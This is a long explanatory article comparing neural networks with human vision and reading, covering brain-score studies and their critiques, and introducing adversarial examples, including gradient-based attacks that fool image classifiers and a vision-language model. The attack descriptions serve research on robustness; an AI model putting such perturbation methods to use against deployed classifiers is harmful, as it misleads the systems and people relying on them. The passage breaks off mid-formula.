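# How neural networks and people process images and language differently, and what adversarial examples show about it

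## Neural networks, human sight and human reading: the basics

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a piece of text, from large numbers of examples. The brain partly inspired their design. On many tasks their answers are now as good as people's or better, but they also fail in ways that people don't. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a network get it wrong. A person would not notice the change, or would dismiss it as noise. Such inputs matter for security, and they also seem to offer evidence on the older question of whether networks and people process images and language in the same way.

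*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes a photograph of a vase of flowers that a network correctly labels as a vase. An attacker then adds a faint pattern that looks like television static. A person still sees a vase of flowers, but the network now labels the picture "cat" with high confidence. Digital images record each pixel's intensity on a scale from 0 to 255, and such an attack can work even if no pixel changes by more than 2 steps.

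The effect has been known for over a decade. The best-known picture, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), shows a panda that a network called GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon after a change no larger than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The effect also occurs in recent models. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar attacked Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures in ordinary sentences. They changed each pixel in a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps by at most 1.6% of its range, and the model described a tabby cat lying on the steps. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the old one was. At that pixel limit, the attack succeeded on 38% of the image pairs they tried, and in about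 80% the model at least confirmed that the new object was present.

### Networks, images and text

A neural network is a function: numbers go in, a long but simple calculation follows, and numbers come out. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe it as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, the weights. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum, for instance "replace anything negative with zero":

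$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the network's parameters, which are the weights $w$ and offsets $b$. It starts from random values, runs an example through the network, measures how far the output was from the right answer, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with more examples, millions of times. AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the current era of computer vision, had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Modern networks are far larger.

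An image reaches a network as an array of numbers. A common format is 224 pixels by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A classifier turns those into one probability for every label on a fixed list (AlexNet's list had 1,000). Its last layer produces a raw score $z_i$ for each label, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

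$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the list held only vase, cat and truck, with scores of 4, 2 and 0. The probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. They always add up to 100%, so a classifier cannot answer "none of these" unless its designers put that on the list. The calculation from pixels to probabilities is roughly smooth, so changing a single pixel a little changes all the probabilities a little, which is what an attacker exploits.

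Text has to be converted into numbers before a network can process it. A program first cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. The network then looks up a list of numbers for each token and calculates with those. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, so its output is again a set of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. A pixel can change by 1% of its range, but a text can only change by swapping, adding or removing whole tokens, because no token lies 1% of the way from "dog" to "cat".

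Two neural network designs dominate. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across every part of an image and repeats this layer after layer, so that later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. At each layer, it recomputes every token's numbers as a mixture of information from the other tokens, with weights that depend on what those tokens contain. Transformers came from language processing, but Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that they also classify images very well when given square patches of an image in place of words. A 224 × 224-pixel image cut into 16 × 16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 14 × 14 = 196 patches.

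### How people see

The human eye delivers nothing like a uniform array. Only the fovea, a spot at the centre of the retina that covers about 2 degrees of the visual field, gives sharp vision; *Perception and Action in Sports* compares the area to a thumbnail at arm's length. Away from it the density of cones, the receptors for colour and fine detail, falls more than tenfold within a few tens of degrees, as Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) report in their review *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*

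People make up for this by moving their eyes about three times a second, in jumps called saccades separated by pauses called fixations. According to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* (Higgins, Leinenger and Rayner, 2014), a saccade lasts about 20 to 50 milliseconds, during which the brain largely suppresses vision, and a fixation lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds. Most evidence suggests that the brain does not stitch these glimpses into one detailed picture. Someone making a peanut butter sandwich looks at the jar, the knife, the bread and their own hands, and hardly at anything else in the room. Beatson and colleagues estimate that memory carries roughly three or four objects across a saccade, in abstract form. In one experiment that Higgins and colleagues describe, a flock of birds in a scene shrank by about a third while the viewer's eyes were moving. Although viewers knew that something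 might change, they reported anything odd only about 10% of the time. So the claim that a person wouldn't notice a difference is weaker than it sounds, because people overlook large changes as well as tiny ones, depending on where and when they are looking.

From the retina, signals pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. The ventral stream, the route that matters for recognising things, runs from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, neurons in V1 respond to edges of a particular orientation in a small patch of the visual field, many neurons in V4 respond to the curvature of an object's outline, and neurons in IT respond to more complex shapes. Activity at the end of the stream distinguishes one object from another but changes comparatively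 little with the object's position, size, pose or background. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, treat this as the key to "core object recognition", which is what a person or monkey can recognise within a single fixation. Most comparisons between networks and brains concern that ability, which is a small part of seeing.

Neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex carry usable information about an object within 150 milliseconds of its appearance. This speed led many researchers to think of recognition as a single sweep from the eye upwards, much like one pass through a convolutional network. But the visual system also has many feedback connections, which standard convolutional networks lack. In *Anatomy of hierarchy*, Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013) injected tracer dyes into the visual areas of macaque monkeys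 and counted the neurons that project to each site. They found more pathways running back from higher to lower areas than running forward, although the forward ones were stronger on average. How much recognition depends on feedback is an open question, so it is unclear how much a fast, one-pass comparison can reveal about ordinary seeing.

### How people read

According to the standard figures given by Higgins and colleagues, readers of alphabetic languages fixate on a point for 225 to 250 milliseconds, jump seven to nine letters at a time, and make 10 to 15% of their eye movements backwards. They look directly at only about 70% of the words. On each fixation, a reader of English gets useful information about letters up to three or four characters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right, but none from the lines above and below. The eyes stay longer on rare words and on words that are hard to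 predict from context, so researchers can use fixation times to measure how difficult a text is as the reader moves through it.

Working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using, is small, so a reader at the bottom of a page remembers the gist of the top but little of its exact wording, and has to look back to recover it. A transformer, by contrast, takes in every token of a passage at full precision, up to a maximum length, and can draw on the first token as directly as the latest.

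### Answers, representations and steps

People and neural networks can give similar answers, have similar internal representations, or compute in similar steps, but similarity in one of these doesn't guarantee similarity in another.

Answers are the easiest thing to compare between neural networks and people. Researchers can show both the same pictures and check whether their labels agree, without examining the inside of the network or the brain.

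A network layer represents a picture as a list of activations, and a set of neurons in the brain represents it as a list of firing rates. The lists have different lengths and their entries have no natural pairing, so researchers often check whether pictures that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other. For example, a bicycle and a unicycle should produce more similar activity than a bicycle and a giraffe. Cadieu and colleagues tested how well each representation supports sorting objects into categories. They showed 1,960 images to two macaques, recorded from 168 sites in IT cortex, and found that the best networks at the time did about as well as the recordings. They left open whether the networks and the cortex use similar mechanisms.

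Of these, the steps are the hardest to determine. One pupil multiplies 12 by 15 by adding up fifteen twelves, another takes ten fifteens and then adds two more, and both write down 180. A teacher can't tell from the right answers which method each pupil used, but might be able to from their mistakes on harder sums. Wichmann and Geirhos make a corresponding distinction between a statistical model of human vision, which only has to predict people's answers, and a mechanistic one, which has to get the causes right. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, similarly warn against confusing a mechanism that is sufficient for a task with one that is necessary. If a network without feedback can recognise a vase, then feedback isn't necessary for the task, but people may still use it.

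An adversarial example shows, on its face, that a network and a person give different answers to the same input. People often conclude that networks process images differently, which is a claim about representations or steps. That conclusion needs a further argument, which could fail in obvious places. For instance, the network receives all of the attacker's static, while a person receives it through an eye that is sharp only at the centre, so some of the difference might arise before recognition begins.

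### Measuring what people perceive

Unlike a classifier, a person doesn't output probabilities. Asking people to name the picture would hide any weaker influence of the static, because anyone shown the altered vase would answer "a vase". Psychologists therefore use forced choice, in which the participant has to pick one of a few options. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered versions of the same picture, one pushed towards "cat" for a network and the other towards "truck", and asked which was more cat-like. Neither looks like a cat, and participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. If the alterations had no effect on them, they would pick each version half the time, so the chance level is 50%. With three options it would be 33.3%.

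At the smallest alteration, 2 steps out of 255, people's choices matched the network's on 52% of trials. A network that wasn't used to make the images matched it on 85.3%. Whether 52% is distinguishable from guessing depends on the number of trials. Guessing gives results around 50%, with a standard error of roughly $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points for $n$ trials, which is 5 points for 100 trials and half a point for 10,000. One person's 52 out of 100 is therefore consistent with guessing, but the same share over the many trials of nearly 400 participants is hard to attribute to chance. The effect is still only a small preference between two pictures of the same thing, and no participant mistook anything for a cat.

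People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used a task in which participants see three images and pick the odd one out. Each of 1,000 triplets had answers from 30 people. On average, the majority answer of 29 people matched the remaining person's answer 67.8% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so a model that predicts 60% of individual answers has covered 26.7 of the 34.5 percentage points between chance and the noise ceiling, or about 77%.

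The network that best predicts people's judgments may not be the one whose representations are most like theirs, even if its score is near the ceiling. Avitan and Golan fitted each of 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments by reweighting its internal features. They then used one network at a time to generate artificial answers, as noisy as real people's, and tested which of the 20 predicted those answers best after fresh fitting. Unlike in an experiment on people, they knew which network was the right one. It predicted the answers best in fewer than 80% of the simulations, even with millions of trials to learn from. Random guessing would have picked it 5% of the time, so the method does provide some information.

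## What it means to call a neural network inspired by the brain

The phrase "inspired by the brain" conflates three claims. The historical claim is that engineers took ideas from neuroscience. The structural claim is that the parts of a network correspond to the parts of a brain. The functional claim is that the two carry out the same computation, whatever they are made of. Only the functional claim gives a reason to expect a network to make exactly the mistakes people make, and researchers dispute it most.

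### What engineers borrowed

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, which treated a neuron as a switch. Their neuron fires if the number of active inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. With two inputs, it computes "A and B" if the threshold is 2 and "A or B" if the threshold is 1. These neurons could not learn, but Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from 1958, added connection weights that change with training. The weighted sum that a modern unit computes comes from both models.

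Convolutional networks were inspired by more specific findings about the brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge of one orientation at one position. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to an edge of one orientation anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at neighbouring positions.

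Kunihiko Fukushima built that arrangement into the Neocognitron in 1980. One layer detects the same small pattern at every position, and the next responds if the pattern appears anywhere nearby. This pair of layers repeats, so later layers respond to larger patterns and depend less on their exact position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network of similar design to read handwritten postcodes, and AlexNet is a much larger descendant of it. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, such networks share with the primate visual system a hierarchy of stages, local connections, and approximate translation equivariance. Translation equivariance means that shifting the picture shifts the activations with it.

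The design of transformers did not come from the visual system. Engineers at Google introduced them in 2017 for translating text. A transformer that classifies images can relate any patch of an image to any other from its first layer, whereas a neuron in V1 responds to a small part of the visual field. The central operation in a transformer is called "attention", a term from psychology, but it only loosely resembles human attention. *Linguistics and human brain*, a review, contrasts the parallel calculation of weights in a model with the neural circuits and chemical modulation behind human attention, and finds no established structural match. *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language* does trace language models to an older and more general source, parallel distributed processing, a research programme of the 1980s that explained thinking as activity spread over many simple units. The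 historical link to the brain is therefore weaker for most models now in use than for AlexNet.

### How the parts compare

A unit in a neural network outputs a single number, whereas a cortical neuron sends spikes, electrical pulses of about a millisecond and nearly constant size. The neuron therefore signals through how often and when it fires. Modellers usually treat a unit's output as a firing rate, which discards the timing. To measure how much else this simplification leaves out, Beniaguev, Segev and London, in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The networks needed five to eight layers, and on that evidence a neuron corresponds to a small network rather than a single unit.

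Neural networks are also wired differently from the brain. Standard convolutional networks lack the visual system's many feedback connections. A cortical neuron typically either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, while an artificial unit's outgoing weights can be some positive and others negative.

Brains and neural networks also differ in how much energy and data they use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 language model, in 2024, on up to 16,000 processors rated at 700 watts each, or about 11 million watts in total. The training text held some 15.6 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times the number of words a child hears by the age of 13, which is under 100 million. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because a child also sees, touches and moves, and starts with whatever evolution has supplied. Veerabadran and colleagues make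 the related point that people learn to see in a moving, three-dimensional world through several senses at once, while standard image networks learn from still pictures that photographers chose to take.

None of this refutes the functional claim, since very different hardware can run the same calculation. The sharpest structural objection concerns how networks learn.

### The trouble with backpropagation

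Training adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. In a deep network this requires working out how much each unit in the middle contributed to a mistake at the end, and backpropagation is the method for doing so. Write $h_l$ for the activity of layer $l$, $W_l$ for the weights leading into it, $z_l = W_l h_{l-1}$ for its weighted sums (leaving out the offsets), and $f$ for the nonlinear rule. Then

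$$\delta_l = (W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot f'(z_l), \qquad \Delta W_l = -\eta\,\delta_l\,h_{l-1}^{\top}$$

Here $\delta_l$ is the error assigned to each unit in layer $l$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The error passes backwards through the same weights that carried activity forwards. Suppose an active unit feeds one output unit through a weight of 2, and that output was 0.5 too high. The error assigned to the active unit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and each of its incoming weights changes in proportion to this error and to the activity that came through that weight.

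Francis Crick, in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), objected that real neurons have no way to carry out backpropagation. Signals travel along an axon in one direction, and backpropagation would need detailed information to travel rapidly back the other way. A brain could have a separate return path, but its connections would have to match the strengths of the forward ones and keep matching as those changed. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. The return path would also have to carry both positive and negative errors without disturbing the ordinary activity on which perception depends.

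Later work has weakened the objection but not removed it. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if the return path has fixed random weights, because the forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. This solves the matching problem for small tasks. But when Bartunov and colleagues (2018) tested this and related schemes on ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which AlexNet had trained, they did far worse than backpropagation. In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues proposed that feedback connections nudge neurons towards a better answer, and that the difference between nudged and un-nudged activity serves as the error signal. Each synapse could then learn from locally available information.

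There is now some evidence from mice, which Francioni and colleagues, in a 2023 preprint, trained to turn a pattern on a screen by changing the activity of a few chosen neurons. Signals in the neurons' outer branches differed in sign depending on whether a neuron's activity helped or hindered the task, roughly as a blame signal should. Song and colleagues (2024) argue instead that the brain settles into the activity that learning ought to produce before it changes its connections. Nobody has shown that cortex computes the quantities in the equations above.

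Backpropagation's lack of biological realism matters less than it might seem to the claim that a trained network works like the brain. Backpropagation sets the network's weights but plays no part when the network classifies a picture. An unbiological training method could still produce a network that recognises images as the brain does, so testing the claim requires examining the trained network.

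### Brain scores for vision

The usual way of looking is to compute a "brain score". Researchers show a person or animal a set of stimuli and record the responses. They give the same stimuli to a network and save the activations of one layer. For each recording site $v$, they fit a linear regression that predicts the response to stimulus $s$ from the network's activations $x_i(s)$:

$$\hat{y}_v(s) = b_v + \sum_i \beta_{vi}\,x_i(s)$$

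They then predict the responses to stimuli that they held back, correlate those predictions with the recordings, and divide by the noise ceiling, which here depends on how reliable the recordings are. A score of 100% means that the network predicts as well as the noise allows. However, the regression is very flexible, because it can combine the activations with any weights, and a layer can have thousands of units. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, warn that this flexibility may make comparisons between models of different sizes less reliable.

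In early work on vision, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported in 2014 that the top layer of a network accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They had optimised the network to recognise objects, and used neural data only for the final regression. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) review this work in *The neural architecture of language*. They report that, across hundreds of model variants, networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted IT responses and human behaviour better, and they take this as strong evidence that the ventral stream works through "something like a deep convolutional feature hierarchy".

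The case for convolutional networks in particular has weakened. Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 networks with recordings from people and found that convolutional networks and transformers predicted activity in the visual cortex about equally well, other things being equal. Training data made more difference than architecture. If designs that copy the visual system score about the same as designs that don't, the scores are little evidence of whether the copied parts matter. The link between a network's performance and its match to the brain has also weakened. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025), Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 models and found that larger ones kept getting closer to human behaviour while their match to neural recordings levelled off.

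Other tests pick up differences that a regression on still photographs can miss. Hénaff and colleagues found in 2019 that when people watch a natural video, successive frames follow a straighter path in their perception than in the raw pixels. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured the same property in networks as the average angle between one frame-to-frame change and the next. Ordinary image classifiers, including transformers, ended with paths more curved than those in the pixels. Adding filters modelled on V1 straightened the paths in the early stages, but the effect did not reliably last into the later ones. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made against it, did work, though no animal learns to see that way.

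### Brain scores for language

Schrimpf and colleagues applied the method to language. They tested 43 models on three sets of recordings from the brain's language areas. Two sets used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, while people read short passages or listened to stories. The third used electrodes on the brain's surface while people read single sentences. The best model was GPT2-XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. It scored close to 100% of the noise ceiling on passages and sentences, and 32% on stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.44), and the researchers concluded that prediction "fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language. Even untrained transformers, with random weights, scored well above chance.

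"Close to 100%" is relative to a ceiling. For the passages, that ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so a perfect model would have explained about a tenth of the variance in the recordings.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, studied the timing of brain activity as people listened to speech. Nine people with epilepsy heard a 30-minute podcast while electrodes on their brains recorded activity. The researchers used a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in a model, to predict activity recorded up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker said the word. When GPT-2, a smaller relative of GPT2-XL, predicted the next word wrongly, activity before the word reflected the wrong prediction, and activity afterwards reflected the word people heard. Goldstein and colleagues inferred that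 brains and language models both predict the next word, measure how unexpected it was when it arrives, and represent words in context. They also wrote that the internal mechanisms differ, which others tend to omit when they cite the result.

#### What else could produce the scores

The first serious problem was that Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other for reasons unrelated to language. A regression can therefore predict the response to a passage's second sentence from the responses to its first and third.

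In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a "model" that contained no language and only marked which sentences were near each other in the same passage. When the data were divided randomly for training and testing, it predicted the brain recordings for the passages better than GPT2-XL did. In a larger reanalysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) instead tested models on whole passages, sentences and stories held out from training, so marking nearby sentences no longer helped. GPT2-XL still predicted the recordings, but less well, and among models that take context into account, the link between next-word prediction and brain score was no longer significant. Idan Blank co-wrote the 2021 study and both critiques.

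They then tried to explain the remaining scores with simple features. For sentences and stories, they used only the position of each word or scan and the rate at which words arrived. For passages, they added GloVe, static embeddings that represent each word with the same numbers in every context. The table compares their results with the original scores from Schrimpf and colleagues.

| Recordings | Original GPT2-XL score (share of ceiling) | Variance GPT2-XL explains that simple features also explain | Sites where adding GPT2-XL still helped |
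|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI | close to 100% | over 85% | about 3.4% of voxels (small cubes of tissue) |
| Sentences, electrodes | close to 100% | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories, fMRI | 32% | nearly 100% | none of 60 regions |

Position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what the untrained network explained in every dataset. Feghhi and colleagues traced the random weights' predictions to sentence length. The random first layer gives each token's numbers a slightly positive average, and the researchers add up these numbers across a sentence, so the total is in effect a word count. This finding removes the main reason for thinking that the transformer design is brain-like in itself.

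The evidence about timing has a similar problem. Neighbouring words are related: "Sherlock" usually comes before "Holmes", so a regression can use "Holmes" to predict activity that "Sherlock" caused, even if the brain predicted nothing. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything. A word's embedding still predicted the sound before the word, and did so better for predictable words. The same happened with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used, even after applying Goldstein and colleagues' control of removing repeated word pairs. The finding about wrong guesses seems open to the same explanation, because GPT-2's guesses depend on the preceding words. These results don't show that brains don't predict.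 Measurements taken after a word arrives, such as slower reading of unexpected words, are separate evidence that brains are sensitive to predictability. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the study, concludes that these methods are correlational and can't establish a mechanism without experiments that intervene.

#### How far the critique reaches

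Some of the simple features are more damaging than others. Sentence length and position are nuisances, but the meanings of words are a large part of what language is for. In the two passage experiments that Feghhi and colleagues analysed, length and position alone accounted for 39% and 61% of what GPT2-XL explained, and adding static word embeddings raised this to 81% and 90%. The difference suggests that the model and the brain share some representation of word meaning. Hadidi and colleagues point out that even position may partly reflect language processing, because activity in many electrodes in the sentence recordings climbs from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. They also limit their conclusions to the three datasets. Studies with longer stories and more data per person often find that models that predict words better also predict brain activity better.

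Two further results are hard to reconcile with a purely deflationary view. Early maps of brain scores looked much the same in both hemispheres, which was surprising because language depends mostly on the left. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* reports that a left-right difference emerges as a model gets better at linguistic form. Word position and word rate don't change as a model learns, so they can't easily explain why the difference emerges. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models tuned to predict brain activity badly did worse on linguistic tasks than models tuned to preserve the match, so what the score measures seems to overlap with something the models use.

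*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It used recordings of brain activity from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Transformers predicted activity in all three languages, in largely overlapping areas. If a transformer's layers mirrored the stages of language processing in the cortex, early and late layers should predict different areas best, but the maps of predicted areas barely changed from layer to layer. Embeddings that took account of context also did not consistently predict activity better than static ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the prediction scores mostly reflect information about words that persists across layers, rather than processing steps shared by transformers and the brain.

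*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports that none of 146 model-brain comparisons passed all four of its strict tests. Simulated data with a planted signal passed all four. Jia applied only two of the tests to comparisons between brain recordings, which passed them in one dataset but not in another. The negative result for the models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models' predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons behind it. The result is therefore little evidence about cases where models predict the recordings successfully.

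A moderate position fits most of the evidence. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) holds that there is at least some correspondence between the representations in language models and those in the brain's language areas, but not a one-to-one correspondence. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for what the models' predictions miss in people's responses to stories and found two main gaps: social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense.

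### What the loose claim commits anyone to

The evidence supports calling neural networks inspired by the brain only in the sense that some designs copied a 1960s account of the visual cortex, units roughly resemble neurons, and a regression can partly predict brain activity from a network's activations. These similarities imply very little about how a network behaves. A brain score is an average over ordinary photographs or sentences, similar to those researchers used to fit the regression. Two systems can agree throughout that sample and still differ outside it, where an attacker searches for inputs that the network gets wrong. Networks with high brain scores can even treat two images as equivalent when they look nothing alike to people. A closer likeness to the brain would not guarantee safety either, because small perturbations can also shift the responses of neurons in monkeys. The panda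 that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon shows that the network and a person don't compute the same function over all images, but the network's design could still have borrowed from the brain.

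## What an adversarial example is

For an image classifier, the definition can be exact. Let $x$ be an image whose numbers run from 0 to 1, $c^*$ its correct label, and $p(c \mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to label $c$. An attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon$$

In words, the network's most probable label for the altered image is wrong, and the size of the alteration is at most ε. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this definition, and most of the field uses something close to it. The attacker also has to keep every number in $x+\delta$ between 0 and 1, or the result would not be an image.

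The formula doesn't include human perception, so researchers pick an ε small enough that the picture should look the same to a person. They then assume that the original label is still right, which it usually is.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most studies use one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. On a 224 × 224-pixel image, an L∞ limit of 4/255 lets the attacker change each of the 150,528 numbers by up to 4 steps on the 0–255 scale. An L2 limit of 2, which is common for the same images, allows only about 1.3 steps per number if the attacker spreads the change evenly, but the attacker could also concentrate it. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 norm of √3 (about 1.73), which is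 within the limit, but an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible.

Neither norm matches what people notice. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible to a person but produces a large distance between the two images, because nearly every pixel changes. Erasing a few important edges can change what a person sees even though the distance is small. Borji would rather count as adversarial any change, including rotation and blur, that makes the network err without changing the correct answer. This definition is closer to what people care about, but it requires someone to decide what each altered picture shows, whereas a computer can check a norm instantly.

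### What does not count

A fooling image is a pattern that looks like nothing in particular to people but that a network confidently labels as an object, such as a lion. It has no correct label, so it is not an adversarial example. It is also weaker evidence about how a network tells objects apart. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that classifiers learn to distinguish one object from another but are not trained to separate objects from meaningless patterns.

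Ordinary mistakes aren't adversarial examples either. Good classifiers mislabel many unaltered photographs because the object is small, half hidden or easy to confuse with something else, and people find some of those photographs hard too.

How much a change to an image affects a network's classification depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. Random noise the same size as an adversarial perturbation can have almost no effect. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

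### How attackers find them

Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect in deep image networks and gave it its name. They had expected a network that recognises objects well to be stable under tiny changes, since a tiny change can't turn one object into another. To test this they chose a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest perturbation that produced it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

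Here $r$ is the perturbation and $f$ gives the network's label. The problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's error relative to the label $l$. This method worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled assorted photographs "ostrich" after an average change of about 1.7 steps out of 255.

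In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the model should give. Standard robustness tests use untargeted attacks, which are easier because any wrong label will do.

The optimiser was slow. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method that needs a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

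$J$ is the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $y$ is the correct label. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to find how each pixel, rather than each weight, affects the error. The attacker then changes every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the error. With an ε of 0.25, this made one network misclassify 89.4% of images of handwritten digits. The digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them easily after a change of this size.

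A linear score shows how changes this small add up. Suppose that "vase" leads "cat" by a score that is a weighted sum of the image's 150,528 numbers, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. With an ε of 4/255, the attacker lowers each number that has a positive weight and raises each number that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and it falls by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 23.6$$

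If the signs are random instead, most of the pushes cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 0.06$$

Suppose the vase leads by 2 points. The attacker could erase that lead by changing each number by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale, a smaller change than an ordinary image file can record. Random noise would typically have to change each number by half its range to do the same.

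Real networks are not linear, but they can be nearly linear over short distances. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that, under mild conditions, one gradient step is very likely to flip the answer of a convolutional network with random weights. Up to a constant, the L2 length of that step is the L2 length of the image divided by the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388 for a 224 × 224-pixel color image.

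Over longer distances a single step becomes unreliable. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that one-step attacks on ImageNet photographs produced error rates of 63% to 69% for limits anywhere from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. A sixteenfold larger budget hardly helped, presumably because the gradient describes the network only near the starting image. The remedy is to take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each:

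$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f(x+\delta^{t-1}), y)\big)\Big)$$

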